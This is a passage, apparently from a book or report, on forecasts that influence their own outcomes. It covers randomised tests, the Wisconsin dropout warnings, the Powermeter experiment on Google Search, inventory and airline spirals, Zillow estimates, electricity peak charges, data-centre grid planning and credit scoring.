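The surest way to get such variation is to assign the forecasts by chance, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did at Oak School. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn this idea into a general test for yes-or-no forecasts:

1. For each new case, toss a fair coin to choose the forecast, ignoring everything known about the case.
2. Give the forecast to whoever would normally act on it, and record the outcome.
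3. Count how often the event happened after each of the two forecasts.
4. Apply a chi-squared test, which measures how far these counts are from what one would expect if the forecast made no difference. If chance alone would produce a discrepancy this large less than 5% of the time, conclude that the forecast influences the outcome.

The test needs only random forecasts, so it can be run before anyone has built a model. This is an advantage over monitoring a deployed model, which may already be doing harm and whose accuracy can change for unrelated reasons, such as a recession.

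Gower-Winter and Krempl also derive a formula for the number of cases needed in each group. If the event happens at rate a after one forecast and at rate b after the other, then

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

where 3.84 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must exceed at the 5% level. Suppose 10% of borrowers default after a favourable forecast and 15% after an unfavourable one. The top of the fraction is 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.4375 and the bottom is 0.005, so N is 3.84 × 87.5, or about 336 borrowers per group. Smaller effects need far more cases. For rates of 10% and 12.5%, N is about 1,230.

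Gower-Winter and Krempl present N as the minimum needed to detect the influence reliably, but a test of this size has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. With 336 borrowers per group, the statistic reaches 3.84 if the observed rates are exactly 10% and 15%. Even if those are the true rates, the observed gap will be smaller by chance about half the time, and the test will then miss the effect. Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detection, which takes about 685 borrowers per group, or about twice as many.

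For any given number of cases, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of outcome rates, one after each forecast, that would take more cases to tell apart than are available. If the default rate is 10% after a favourable forecast and the lender can test 100 borrowers per group, the region includes any unfavourable forecast that raises the rate to less than about 20%. With 1,000 per group, the limit falls to about 12.8%. An auditor who finds no influence should therefore report how large an influence the test could have missed.

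Gower-Winter and Krempl ran a case study on data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated the left or right position as the forecast and a click as the outcome. In the full data for men, position affected clicks (p = 0.014), but the effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. They found no effect in the data for women (p = 0.87) and took this to mean that position may not matter for women. But a test that misses the men's effect about half the time at that sample size could easily miss a similar or smaller effect among women.

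The test also compares only averages. If an unfavourable forecast makes some borrowers default and frightens an equal number into repaying, the effects cancel out and the test shows no difference. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out influence, though a positive one is good evidence of it. The auditor may also have to wait years for the outcomes, as with most loans.

### The cost of false forecasts

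Random forecasts are often false, and people act on them. If unfavourable forecasts raise the default rate from 10% to 15%, giving them to 685 borrowers causes about 34 extra defaults. To detect a smaller rise, from 10% to 12.5%, with the same reliability, the lender would need about 2,500 borrowers per group and would cause more extra defaults, about 63. If the lender told the borrowers or loan officers that the forecasts were random, they would ignore the forecasts, and the test would no longer measure how people respond to forecasts they believe.

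Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that when a forecast's influence is subtle and testing for it is costly or unethical, it may be wrong to use a machine-learning model at all, unless another method can detect the influence. This rule is strict, since a weak influence does little to any one person. But a small rise in the default rate among millions of borrowers means many more defaults, and a lender that skips the test may cause them without knowing.

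Gentler forms of randomisation include giving only favourable false forecasts, as at Oak School, and adding a small random amount to the model's real forecast. The second method shows the effect of small changes in the forecast but not of large ones. Some organisations already add such noise to protect people's privacy, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that an auditor can use it if the organisation keeps a record of the forecasts it released.

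Another option is to randomise which institutions receive a forecasting system, so that nobody gets a false forecast. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US Department of Education did this in 2014 with dropout warnings in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools with the warnings had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades. Such a trial measures the effect of the whole system, including any accompanying training, but can't isolate the effect of labelling a particular pupil.

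### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Pupils just above and just below a cut-off are almost alike, so which label they receive is nearly random. A sudden difference in their outcomes at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the label. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Perdomo and colleagues used it to study the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin launched in 2012.

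The system predicted each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 characteristics such as attendance, test scores and family income. It labelled pupils high risk if their forecast was below about 75.5%, low risk if it was above about 81.5%, and moderate risk in between. These cutoffs came from a threshold of 78.5%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on either side. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it. If the help worked, a high-risk label would be self-defeating, because it would make the pupil more likely to graduate on time.

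Perdomo and colleagues had graduation records for about 215,000 pupils who had received forecasts in eighth grade. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The forecasts evidently ranked pupils well, but these figures don't show whether the labels helped anyone.

The researchers studied pupils within one percentage point of each cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points compared with a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. For a moderate label compared with a low one,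 the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

The study began with 215,000 pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to the cut-off for the high-risk comparison. The design also has to estimate how graduation changes with the score on each side of the cut-off, which makes the result less precise. By a rough calculation, assigning the label by lottery among the same pupils would have halved the margin of error. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the label changed the graduation rate by nearly 10 points. A rise of 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so the study could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

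The comparison looks sound. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, as they might have if someone had adjusted them to get a particular label, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance, family income and other characteristics. The estimate for the high-risk label varied from 5.7 points when the researchers halved the range of scores included to 2.4 when they doubled it, but every interval included zero.

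The result applies only to pupils near the cut-off. A pupil with a 40% chance of graduating might benefit more or less from a warning than one with a 75% chance. The design also measures only the effect of the label. Staff could see the score as well, and any effect of the score that did not depend on the label would not appear as a jump at the cut-off.

Even so, the study's results suggest that most of the system's error was in the forecasts themselves, rather than the result of schools helping pupils after a warning. The forecasts were much too pessimistic. White pupils with a forecast of around 35%, for example, graduated about 80% of the time. To account for that gap, the warnings would have had to raise graduation by 45 points, and the highest figure in any of the study's confidence intervals for the high-risk label is 15.5. The effect could in principle be much larger for pupils so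 far below the cut-off.

### Performative power

Outside auditors can't randomise a platform's forecasts from within, and the platform may not want to give them its data. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a quantity that outsiders can partly measure. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and z_f(u) what the same user would do if the firm took action f, such as switching to a different ranking. The firm's performative power is

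P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how different the two behaviours are and E is the average over chance. In words, P is the average change in behaviour that the firm could cause with its most influential available action. The auditor has to choose which users, actions and behaviours to count. If one ranking makes half the users watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less, total viewing is unchanged but P is at least ten minutes.

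The definition of performative power was meant for competition cases, where regulators usually have to decide which firms belong to the same market before they can judge how powerful one of them is. That is hard for a free service that deals with viewers, advertisers and video makers at once. Regulators can measure performative power without defining the market first, because a firm's actions will change users' behaviour less if those users have good alternatives.

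Since P is a maximum, the effect of any single action is a lower bound for it. Hardt and colleagues use the action of swapping the first two items on a page. Let β be the size of the average change this causes in the chance of a click on the item that was originally first. The firm could make the swap for every user, so P is at least the average effect of doing so. That effect counts changes in clicks on all the items, so it is at least as large as the effect on the originally first item alone. The average size of the individual changes for that item can't be smaller than the size of their average, so P ≥ β. The argument assumes that what one user sees does not affect what another clicks, which would fail if users shared videos with their friends.

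This lets an auditor reuse existing research. In 2015 Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam studied advertisements beside search results, comparing those that had narrowly won the top position with those that had narrowly missed it. Advertisements in the second position received an average of 0.02326 clicks each time they appeared. Moving to the top position added 0.0048, an increase of about 21%. By the argument above, the search engine's performative power over these clicks was at least 0.0048.

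A firm's performative power, P, also limits how much it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a firm trains its model on existing data in the ordinary way, its performative risk is at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L is the fastest rate at which the error changes as a data point moves. A firm with little power therefore gains little by steering. An auditor who wants to clear a firm of steering needs an upper bound on P, but experiments like these provide only a lower bound, so they can't show that a firm lacks power.

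Hardt and colleagues treat a high value of P as a reason to investigate further, and say that showing harm takes additional arguments. A search engine uses its power well, for example, when it moves a fraudulent site from first place to tenth.

### An experiment on Google Search

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power without Google's cooperation. They built Powermeter, a browser extension that rearranged search results on the user's own screen. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, while it applied a randomly chosen arrangement. It might leave the page unchanged, swap two of the first three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. A participant who repeated a search saw the same arrangement.

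Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The researchers discarded clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably, and all clicks from each person's first four days, when knowing they were in a study might have changed their behaviour. That left 45,625 clicks.

Google's top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it to second place, it received 24%, a loss of 44%. When moved to third place, it lost more than half its clicks. In searches where Google showed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and had advertisements and boxes above it, compared with being first on a page without them.

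In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that all these rankings were therefore close to performatively stable. A search engine operator who judged the ranking only by the resulting clicks would have found little wrong with any of them. Relevance also affected clicks, since the result Google ranked first drew more clicks in that position than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

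The researchers apply their figures to Google's treatment of rival price-comparison services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The measured loss for the first result was 66%, which the researchers reduce by a fifth, to about 53%, to allow for a weaker effect in second place. If a rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is among the top two results, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's traffic. The 80% is realistic, since the Commission found shares of up to 82%, but the 70% is only an illustration. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a search engine has much power over a site only if it can easily redirect its users and the site gets many of its visitors from searches.

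The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public, though the loss from a two-place drop was similar to one the Commission had reported for Britain. The experiment also had to keep its changes small, because noticeably worse results might have led participants to change how they searched, and one search would then have affected the next. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week for this reason. The figures therefore describe how people respond to small changes they don't notice, and are probably a poor guide to what people would do if a search engine ranked good results low for months.

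### When existing records are enough

Auditors who can't run an experiment and have no suitable cut-off can try to train a new model that predicts the outcome from both the person's characteristics and the forecast the person received. If this works, they can use it to estimate what would happen under a different forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2022) call this method "predicting from predictions" and identify three conditions under which it can work.

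If the old model's forecasts contained some randomness, the records support conclusions about any new forecast that the old model had some chance of giving to similar people.

An auditor can also detect a forecast's influence from past records if the forecasts followed a more complicated pattern than the outcomes would have followed without them. Suppose that, apart from the forecast's influence, the risk of default rises in a straight line with a borrower's debt, while the lender's forecast rises with the square of the debt. Any curve in the default rates must then come from the forecast. But if risk naturally rises with the square of the debt, the records will look the same even when the forecast has no influence, so the auditor has to know the natural pattern from some other source.

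The remaining condition is that the model sorted people into separate classes, as Wisconsin's did. The auditor can then use the jumps between classes to find the forecast's effect near each cut-off. To apply the result to everyone, the auditor has to assume that a label changes people's outcomes by the same amount whatever their characteristics.

In simulations based on American census data, the method predicted outcomes well under a new model when one of these conditions held. When none did, including the old forecast made the predictions worse than leaving it out. Leaving it out can also cause errors. Suppose each point added to a forecast raises the outcome by 0.3 points, and a lender adopts a new model whose forecasts for some borrowers are 20 points higher. A prediction based on the old records that ignores the forecast's effect will then be 6 points too low for those borrowers. Mendler-Dünner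 and colleagues advise using the method for small changes to a model and introducing large changes gradually.

Perdomo and colleagues tried the method in Wisconsin as a second check. A model that included the state's forecasts predicted graduation no better than one that left them out, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.862. This is weak evidence that the forecasts had no influence. The pupils' characteristics determined the forecasts almost completely, because the only randomness came from slight differences between the models that the state trained each year. The method may therefore have been unable to detect an influence even if there was one.

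### What an audit log must hold

All of these tests depend on records, and Wisconsin's were incomplete. The state ran its system from 2012 to 2023 without systematically collecting data on how schools responded to the warnings, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Perdomo and colleagues could see which districts had logged in only from 2018 onwards, and could not see which counsellors had looked at which pupils. If the labels had no effect, who should answer for the failure depends on whether staff never read them, read them and did nothing, or gave help that did not work, and nobody can tell which of these happened.

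A useful log begins with the forecast exactly as the system issued it, including the score, label, date, model version and the information the model used. A later reconstruction may be wrong, because the model or the pupil's record may have changed since. The log also needs to show who saw the forecast and when, since a forecast that nobody saw can't have influenced anyone.

The log next needs to record the action taken, including a decision to do nothing. For a school, this means which pupils received tutoring or counselling, how much they received, and whether the forecast was the reason. The log then needs the outcome for everyone, whatever their forecast. Ideally, the people who record the outcome haven't seen the forecast, so that a teacher's expectations, for example, can't influence the marks.

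The log should also record any randomisation, including the probability of each forecast or action a person could have received. Evaluators need those probabilities to calculate the weights described earlier for pupils who went without support. Organisations should keep this log from the first day, even if the law doesn't require an audit, because they can't recover most of the information later.

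A log doesn't have to contain everything about a person. Powermeter recorded which arrangement appeared and which position participants clicked, but not what they searched for or which sites they visited. That was enough to measure Google's influence, but not to study whether the influence was greater for, say, medical searches than for shopping.

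## Demand forecasts

A business forecasts demand to decide how much to supply, and its supply limits how much it can sell. Suppose customers want 80, 100 or 120 loaves a day from a shop, with equal probability. The shop stocks as many loaves as it forecasts, and each new forecast is its average daily sales under the previous one. If the first forecast is 100, the shop sells 80 loaves on a third of days and 100 on the rest, which averages 93.3. With that as the new forecast, average sales fall to 88.9, then to 85.9, and the forecasts keep falling towards 80.

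When the shop forecasts and stocks 80 loaves, it sells exactly 80 every day, so its measured error is zero. Customers still want 100 loaves on average, so a fifth of demand goes unmet. The shop has no record of this unmet demand because its till records only sales. A forecast of 80 is a fixed point, and so is any lower forecast, since a shop that stocks 50 loaves always sells 50.

The shop's forecasts appear to become more accurate as they fall. The average gap between forecast and sales is 6.7 loaves when the forecast is 100, 4.4 when it is 93.3, and zero when it is 80. Meanwhile, the average gap between forecast and demand rises from 13.3 loaves to 20. The shop can't calculate the gap between forecast and demand from its sales, but it can count how often it sells out, which is two days in three while the forecast is falling and every day once it reaches 80.

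*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows the same decline in a simulation of exponential smoothing, a common method that gives recent sales more weight. Once the simulated business ran out of stock, its stock levels kept deteriorating and its lost sales accumulated. The paper adds that a real inventory manager would step in before the problem became that severe. A manager who sees the empty shelves probably would, but intervention is less likely where software places the orders.

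The paper's remedy is a Tobit model, which treats sales on a sold-out day as a lower limit on demand. This works if the shop has stock left over on some days. When it stocks 80, it sells out every day, and its records show only that daily demand is at least 80, which is equally consistent with an average of 90 or 200.

The shop then has to overstock occasionally to find out. If it stocks 120 loaves on one randomly chosen day in ten, it sells an average of 100 on those days and throws away 20, so the average waste over the whole period is two loaves a day. It must also base its forecast on sales from those days alone, because if it averages them with sales from the other days, the forecast settles at 85.

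### Airline seats

An airline can make a similar mistake even when it serves every customer, if it misrecords what they wanted. Airlines sell some seats on a flight at a low fare and hold others back for people who will pay the full fare. The number they hold back is the protection level. Under Littlewood's rule, a standard method, the airline holds back one more seat as long as the full fare times the chance of selling that seat at full fare exceeds the low fare. If the low fare is 70% of the full fare, full-fare demand should exceed the protection level on about 70% of flights.

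The rule requires a forecast of full-fare demand, which the airline usually bases on past full-fare sales. But some customers buy the full fare only when they can't get the low one. When the airline releases more cheap seats, these customers take them and full-fare sales fall. The airline then lowers its forecast of full-fare demand and releases still more cheap seats on the next flight. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) call this the spiral-down effect and analyse it in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*.

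The protection level is the number of seats the airline holds back for full-fare passengers. With a low fare at 70% of the full fare, the rule aims for full-fare sales to be at or below this level on 30% of flights. If the share is higher, the airline's updates lower the level on balance. When the cheap seats sell out, full-fare sales can't exceed the number of seats held back, so every such flight adds to the share, and the airline interprets this as weak demand.

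An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), gives an example with 100 seats. On average, 50 customers who want only the low fare arrive first, followed by 50 who will accept either fare and 50 who will buy only the full fare. The best protection level is 95. An airline that wrongly assumed 75 customers wanted only the low fare and 75 only the full fare, and never updated its forecast, would hold back 70 seats. An airline that starts by holding back all 100 and learns from its sales does much worse. In simulations, its protection level fell towards zero, the worst possible value. By a rough calculation, this reduces revenue per flight from about 96 full fares to about 71.

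Airlines have long tried to estimate demand from customers they turned away, a practice called unconstraining. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) mentions recent work that combines it with machine learning. But unconstraining alone doesn't prevent the spiral. In another of the 2004 examples, the airline also counts customers who arrive after the plane is full, but its estimate of full-fare demand still depends on the protection level. The flexible customers bought cheap tickets and were never turned away, so the airline counted them as low-fare demand.

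The airline needs a model of what each customer would buy from any set of fares. To estimate one, it needs data from flights that offered different fares to similar customers. It can get this data by closing the cheap fare early on randomly chosen flights, much as a shop can overstock to learn how much customers would buy.

Airlines can detect the spiral by tracking the share of flights on which full-fare customers fill every seat held back for them. In the example, this share should be about 70%, but it approaches 100% as the protection level falls. Comparing forecast with actual full-fare sales would not expose the spiral, because the two agree more closely as it proceeds.

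### Home price estimates

A price forecast can influence outcomes without restricting what anyone can buy. The American property site Zillow publishes estimates, called Zestimates, of the market value of about 104 million homes. Sellers may consult them when setting an asking price. Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for the same homes and comparable ones.

Estimates and prices would agree to some extent even if nobody read the estimates, because both reflect the quality of the home. To isolate the estimates' effect on prices, *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) uses three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Each change suddenly moved the estimates for most homes, although the homes had not changed. The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not happen to revalue the same features as the algorithm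 at the same time.

Fu and colleagues found that a 1% higher estimate led sellers to ask for 0.73% more. The increase was 0.58% when the researchers used only listings within about a month of an algorithm change. The direct effect on buyers was much smaller. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08%.

Nikhil Malik had earlier suggested, using a theoretical model, that this loop could be self-fulfilling. Fu and colleagues ran simulations based on their measurements and found instead that errors soon fade. Each effect is less than one for one, so an error shrinks at every stage, as it does when a response function has a slope below 1. Zillow also averages over many comparable homes, which lets high and low errors cancel. They checked this against the disturbance to house prices after the United States declared a Covid-19 emergency in March 2020. Gaps between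 neighbourhoods with upward and downward disturbances closed within a few months. Averaging gives less protection when an error affects all the homes in a neighbourhood in the same direction.

Zillow's published accuracy figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In March 2022 it claimed a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. For a home on the market, the algorithm uses the asking price, which an earlier estimate may have influenced. The error of the last estimate before listing is a fairer measure, although that estimate may have influenced the seller too. Zillow could measure this influence by hiding its estimates for a random sample of homes and comparing its errors on those homes with its errors on the rest.

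### Electricity peaks that move

Forecasts of peak electricity demand can be self-defeating. A grid needs enough power stations and lines for its busiest hours, so some grids charge large customers according to how much they use in those hours. Because the customers don't know in advance which hours will count, they forecast the peaks and cut their use when one seems likely, which can prevent the peak.

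In Ontario, a large customer's share of a charge called the Global Adjustment depends on its use during the five peak hours of a 12-month period. By 2017 this charge covered more than 80% of the province's electricity supply costs. The Ontario Energy Board's Market Surveillance Panel calculated in *The Industrial Conservation Initiative* (2018) that a megawatt-hour used in a peak hour of 2016 cost a large customer about C$104,000, compared with an average market price of C$16. Large customers connected directly to the transmission grid cut their use by up to 42% on peak days that year, compared with 26% in 2011. The panel put the total reduction at about 1,200 megawatts, assuming that customers on local networks, whose hourly use it could not see, responded in the same way.

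As the panel points out, each customer has to predict how the others will respond, because their cuts can move the peak. Suppose demand would reach 84,000 MW on Monday and 82,000 MW on Tuesday if nobody cut their use, and that customers cut 3,500 MW on whichever day a forecaster names. If the forecaster names Monday, demand that day falls to 80,500 MW and Tuesday becomes the peak. If the forecaster names Tuesday, Monday remains the peak, so either forecast would be wrong. Customers can protect themselves by cutting on both days, but they then lose production twice. In Ontario in 2016, when the hottest days were spread over several weeks, customers cut their use on many days that turned out not to count.

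Texas has a similar scheme called four coincident peak, or 4CP. A large customer's transmission charges for the following year depend on its use in the busiest 15 minutes of each month from June to September. In June 2024 most operators thought the month's peak had come on Thursday the 27th, according to Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*. Many large customers kept cutting their use over the next few days, but nearly all stopped on Sunday the 30th, which turned out to be the peak by 230 MW. Any one of several Bitcoin mines in Texas was large enough to have moved the peak on its own.

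Even when customers predict the peak correctly, their cuts may come at the wrong time for the grid. Texas has so much solar power that the grid is often under the most strain in the evening, at the net peak, when demand minus wind and solar output is highest. A Charles River Associates report, included in Collins (2026), *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response*, examined 24 days in the summer of 2024. Customers cut an average of 3,509 MW in the hour ending at 5 pm, when the 4CP peak often falls, but only 1,331 MW at the net peak. The grid operator, ERCOT, had chosen days with large cuts at 5 pm, which exaggerates the difference. But a sample of households showed the same pattern on 20 June 2023, a day chosen for its high net peak. They cut their use by 25% in the hour ending at 5 pm and by about 3% at the net peak.

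Other customers pay the costs that successful forecasters avoid. The Ontario panel estimates that the scheme moved C$1.2 billion of costs to households and small businesses in 2017, raising their electricity costs by 10%. Large customers also avoided some demand on the grid by generating their own power instead of using less. A customer could install its own gas generator for C$105,000 to C$135,000 per megawatt a year and save about C$520,000 by running it in the five peak hours.

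When customers cut their use at the peak, comparing a forecast with metered demand makes an accurate forecast look wrong. Ontario's demand peaked at 24,862 MW on 24 June 2025, after customers had cut 1,600 MW under the scheme, according to the *2025 Year in Review* from IESO, the province's grid operator. A forecast that demand would reach 26,462 MW without those cuts would have been correct, yet 1,600 MW above metered demand. Evaluators should add the cuts back before scoring such a forecast, and score the forecast of the cuts separately. To judge the scheme, they should measure how much customers cut at the net peak.

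Grid operators also build customers' response into their forecasts. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), its long-term load forecast, assumes that large flexible customers such as cryptocurrency mines reduce their use to 50% during the summer's coincident peak hours. If they do, the forecast can still be correct after publication. The assumption is based on these customers' past behaviour, so it may fail if the charges for peak use change.

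Texas is planning such a change. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires regulators to revise the transmission charges by the end of 2026. In July, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) published draft amendments that would use 12 peaks a year instead of four, each measured over 30 minutes. At the 2025 transmission rate, avoiding one peak now saves about $17,000 per megawatt. With 12 peaks, it would save about $5,700, so customers would have less reason to try to avoid any single peak and would lose less if they failed to avoid one.

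### Forecasts that lead to construction

Utilities also need forecasts years ahead, because lines and power stations take a long time to build. In Texas, much of the uncertainty now comes from data centres, many of them for AI. Developers tell utilities how much power their planned sites will need, and these requests enter ERCOT's connection queue. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the queue had reached 474,000 MW by August 2026. That is more than five times the grid's 2023 demand record of about 85,500 MW.

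Planners can't assume that large sites will draw all the power they request. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that ERCOT had approved large sites to draw 6,779 MW, over 90% of it for data centres and cryptocurrency mines. The most they had ever drawn at once was 3,352 MW, about half. The sites' individual peaks added up to 4,616 MW, so part of the gap arose because they peaked at different times. The final gap could be smaller, since new sites may take time to reach full use.

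If a utility builds for demand that doesn't arrive, someone still has to pay for the construction. Suppose a new line costs $100 million a year and the utility expects data centres to use all of its capacity. If only half the demand arrives and the data centres pay in proportion to their use, other customers have to cover the remaining $50 million. With a minimum charge based on the capacity they requested, the data centres' developers would bear that cost instead.

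It can also be hard to tell afterwards that a forecast was too high. Spare capacity may attract customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the extra demand then makes the forecast look accurate.

Texas regulators have tried to make developers bear more of these costs, but their proposals have varied in strength. K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026) summarises draft recommendations from March 2026 that would have large customers pay part of the cost of grid upgrades. *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* (Webb, 2026) reports that in May the commission's staff proposed that certain large users pay a minimum amount towards power lines. In August, *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) described a plan to make data centres pay for the wires that connect them,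 but whether they would also pay directly for the wider grid work had not been settled.

The commission weakened its connection rules before adopting them in September. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) reports that it replaced a proposed non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt with a flat $100,000 charge for starting a connection study. A developer requesting 1,000 MW would have paid $50 million under the proposal but now pays the same study charge as one requesting 100 MW, so exaggerating a request doesn't raise the charge. Developers also provide financial security, but if they leave capacity unused, the utility takes what they owe and returns the rest. The dropped fee had a different fault, because it would have charged accurate and exaggerated requests alike. A deposit that the utility returned as the promised demand arrived would penalise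 only the exaggeration.

In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data-centre connections while the state audited the queue. Environmental regulators had separately paused permits for data centres on Abbott's orders, and resumed reviewing them in November, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

A contract can assign the risk for a single project. In December 2026 the commission approved a $500 million gas plant that El Paso Electric will build for a Meta data centre, on condition that Meta pays all the plant's costs (Walton, 2026, *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta*). Meta bears the loss if it needs less power than it expects. The plant will start separate from the wider grid but could connect to it later, and the regulators asked state lawmakers to address the question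 of costs.

Regulators should check these forecasts by comparing the power each developer requested with the power its site draws by the promised date, counting cancelled projects as zero. The error in total electricity demand is a poor check, because extra demand in a hot summer could hide a shortfall in data centres. Regulators could then discount new requests according to how past ones turned out. But under the September rules, a utility doesn't have to report unused capacity to ERCOT until the customer is 24 months behind schedule. By then, other companies may have built to serve demand that hasn't appeared.

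## Credit scores

A credit score is a forecast of whether someone will repay a debt. Many American lenders use FICO scores, on which a higher number means a lower risk, and a lender can convert any such score into a probability of default. The lender uses the score to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. A riskier rating can bring a higher rate, and the higher repayments can cause the predicted default, as Fybish and Susnjak describe. The default enters the records on which the lender trains its next model, which then rates similar people as high risks. If the lender refuses the loan, the records don't show whether the applicant would have repaid.

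### One borrower with two correct scores

Suppose a borrower has an 8% risk of default at an interest rate of 10%, and a 12% risk at a rate of 20%. The lender charges 10% interest to people who score below 10% and 20% interest to everyone else. Scores of 8% and 12% are then both fixed points. If the model predicts 8%, the borrower gets the low rate and the risk is 8%. If it predicts 12%, the borrower gets the high rate and the risk is 12%.

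Now suppose Eastville and Westville each have 1,000 such borrowers, but Westville's have always paid the high rate. The lender's model accounts for where people live, so it gives scores of 8% in Eastville and 12% in Westville. 80 people default in Eastville and 120 in Westville, so the model is calibrated in both towns, and retraining it changes nothing. The lender's records would look the same if the people of Westville were simply worse at repaying.

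Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that lenders could forecast the risk of default at each interest rate. These forecasts would be the same in both towns, but the lender might still charge Westville more. On one-year loans of $1,000, if defaulters repay nothing, the lender gets back an average of $1,012 at the low rate and $1,056 at the high one, so it earns more from Westville despite the 40 extra defaults. Eastville's forecast has the better Brier score, at 0.074 against 0.106, so a data scientist rewarded for accuracy and a manager rewarded for profit would prefer different scores for the same borrower.

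### How much default the interest rate causes

In this example, adding ten points to the interest rate adds four points to the risk of default. A lender can't easily check this figure in its records, because the rate also affects who borrows. People who expect to repay may turn down an expensive loan that people in difficulty accept. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a market where this selection is the rate's only effect. Higher rates there drive away the safer borrowers, so the default rate rises although nobody's own risk has changed.

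A lender can separate an interest rate's effect on repayment from its effect on who borrows by changing the rate after the borrower has accepted it. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports an experiment by a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. In 2003 it mailed offers at random interest rates to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records, and 4,348 of them took out loans. The loan officer learned the actual rate only after approving the applicant, and in 41% of cases it was lower than the offer. People who had accepted the same offer paid different rates by chance, so any difference in how well they repaid was due to the rate they paid.

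The differences were small. Each percentage point off the monthly rate reduced the share of months in which borrowers were behind on payments by 0.6 points, from an average of 22%, a marginally significant result. For loans in collection, 12% of the total, the estimate was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about one point either way. Borrowers who had accepted higher offers repaid slightly worse at the same final rate, which would indicate selection, but chance could explain that difference too. Most of the loans lasted only four months, so a higher rate had little time to add to the debt.

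The lender also promised 47% of the borrowers, again chosen at random, that they would keep their rate on further loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. These borrowers defaulted 13% to 21% less than the average, depending on the measure. Karlan and Zinman's rough estimate that borrowers' incentives explain 13% to 21% of default comes from this promise, so it doesn't measure the effect of the current interest rate. The result does suggest another way for a low score to fulfil itself, because someone who expects expensive credit next time, or none, has less to lose by defaulting now.

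*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses a larger and longer experiment. In March 2007 a Mexican bank randomly assigned new terms to 144,000 people who already held its credit card, with interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months. Because they had the card before the rates changed, the new rates could not have influenced who took it. At 45%, about 19% of cardholders defaulted. A rate of 15% lowered the default rate by 2.5 percentage points, or about 0.84 points for each ten-point cut in the interest rate.

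Mexican central bank regulators predicted that the 30-point cut would reduce default by 8.6 points over 18 months, but it reduced default by only 1.03 points. The cut had no detectable effect on default among the newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months and defaulted at a rate of 36%. Castellanos and colleagues conjecture that these customers valued the card more because they had fewer other sources of credit.

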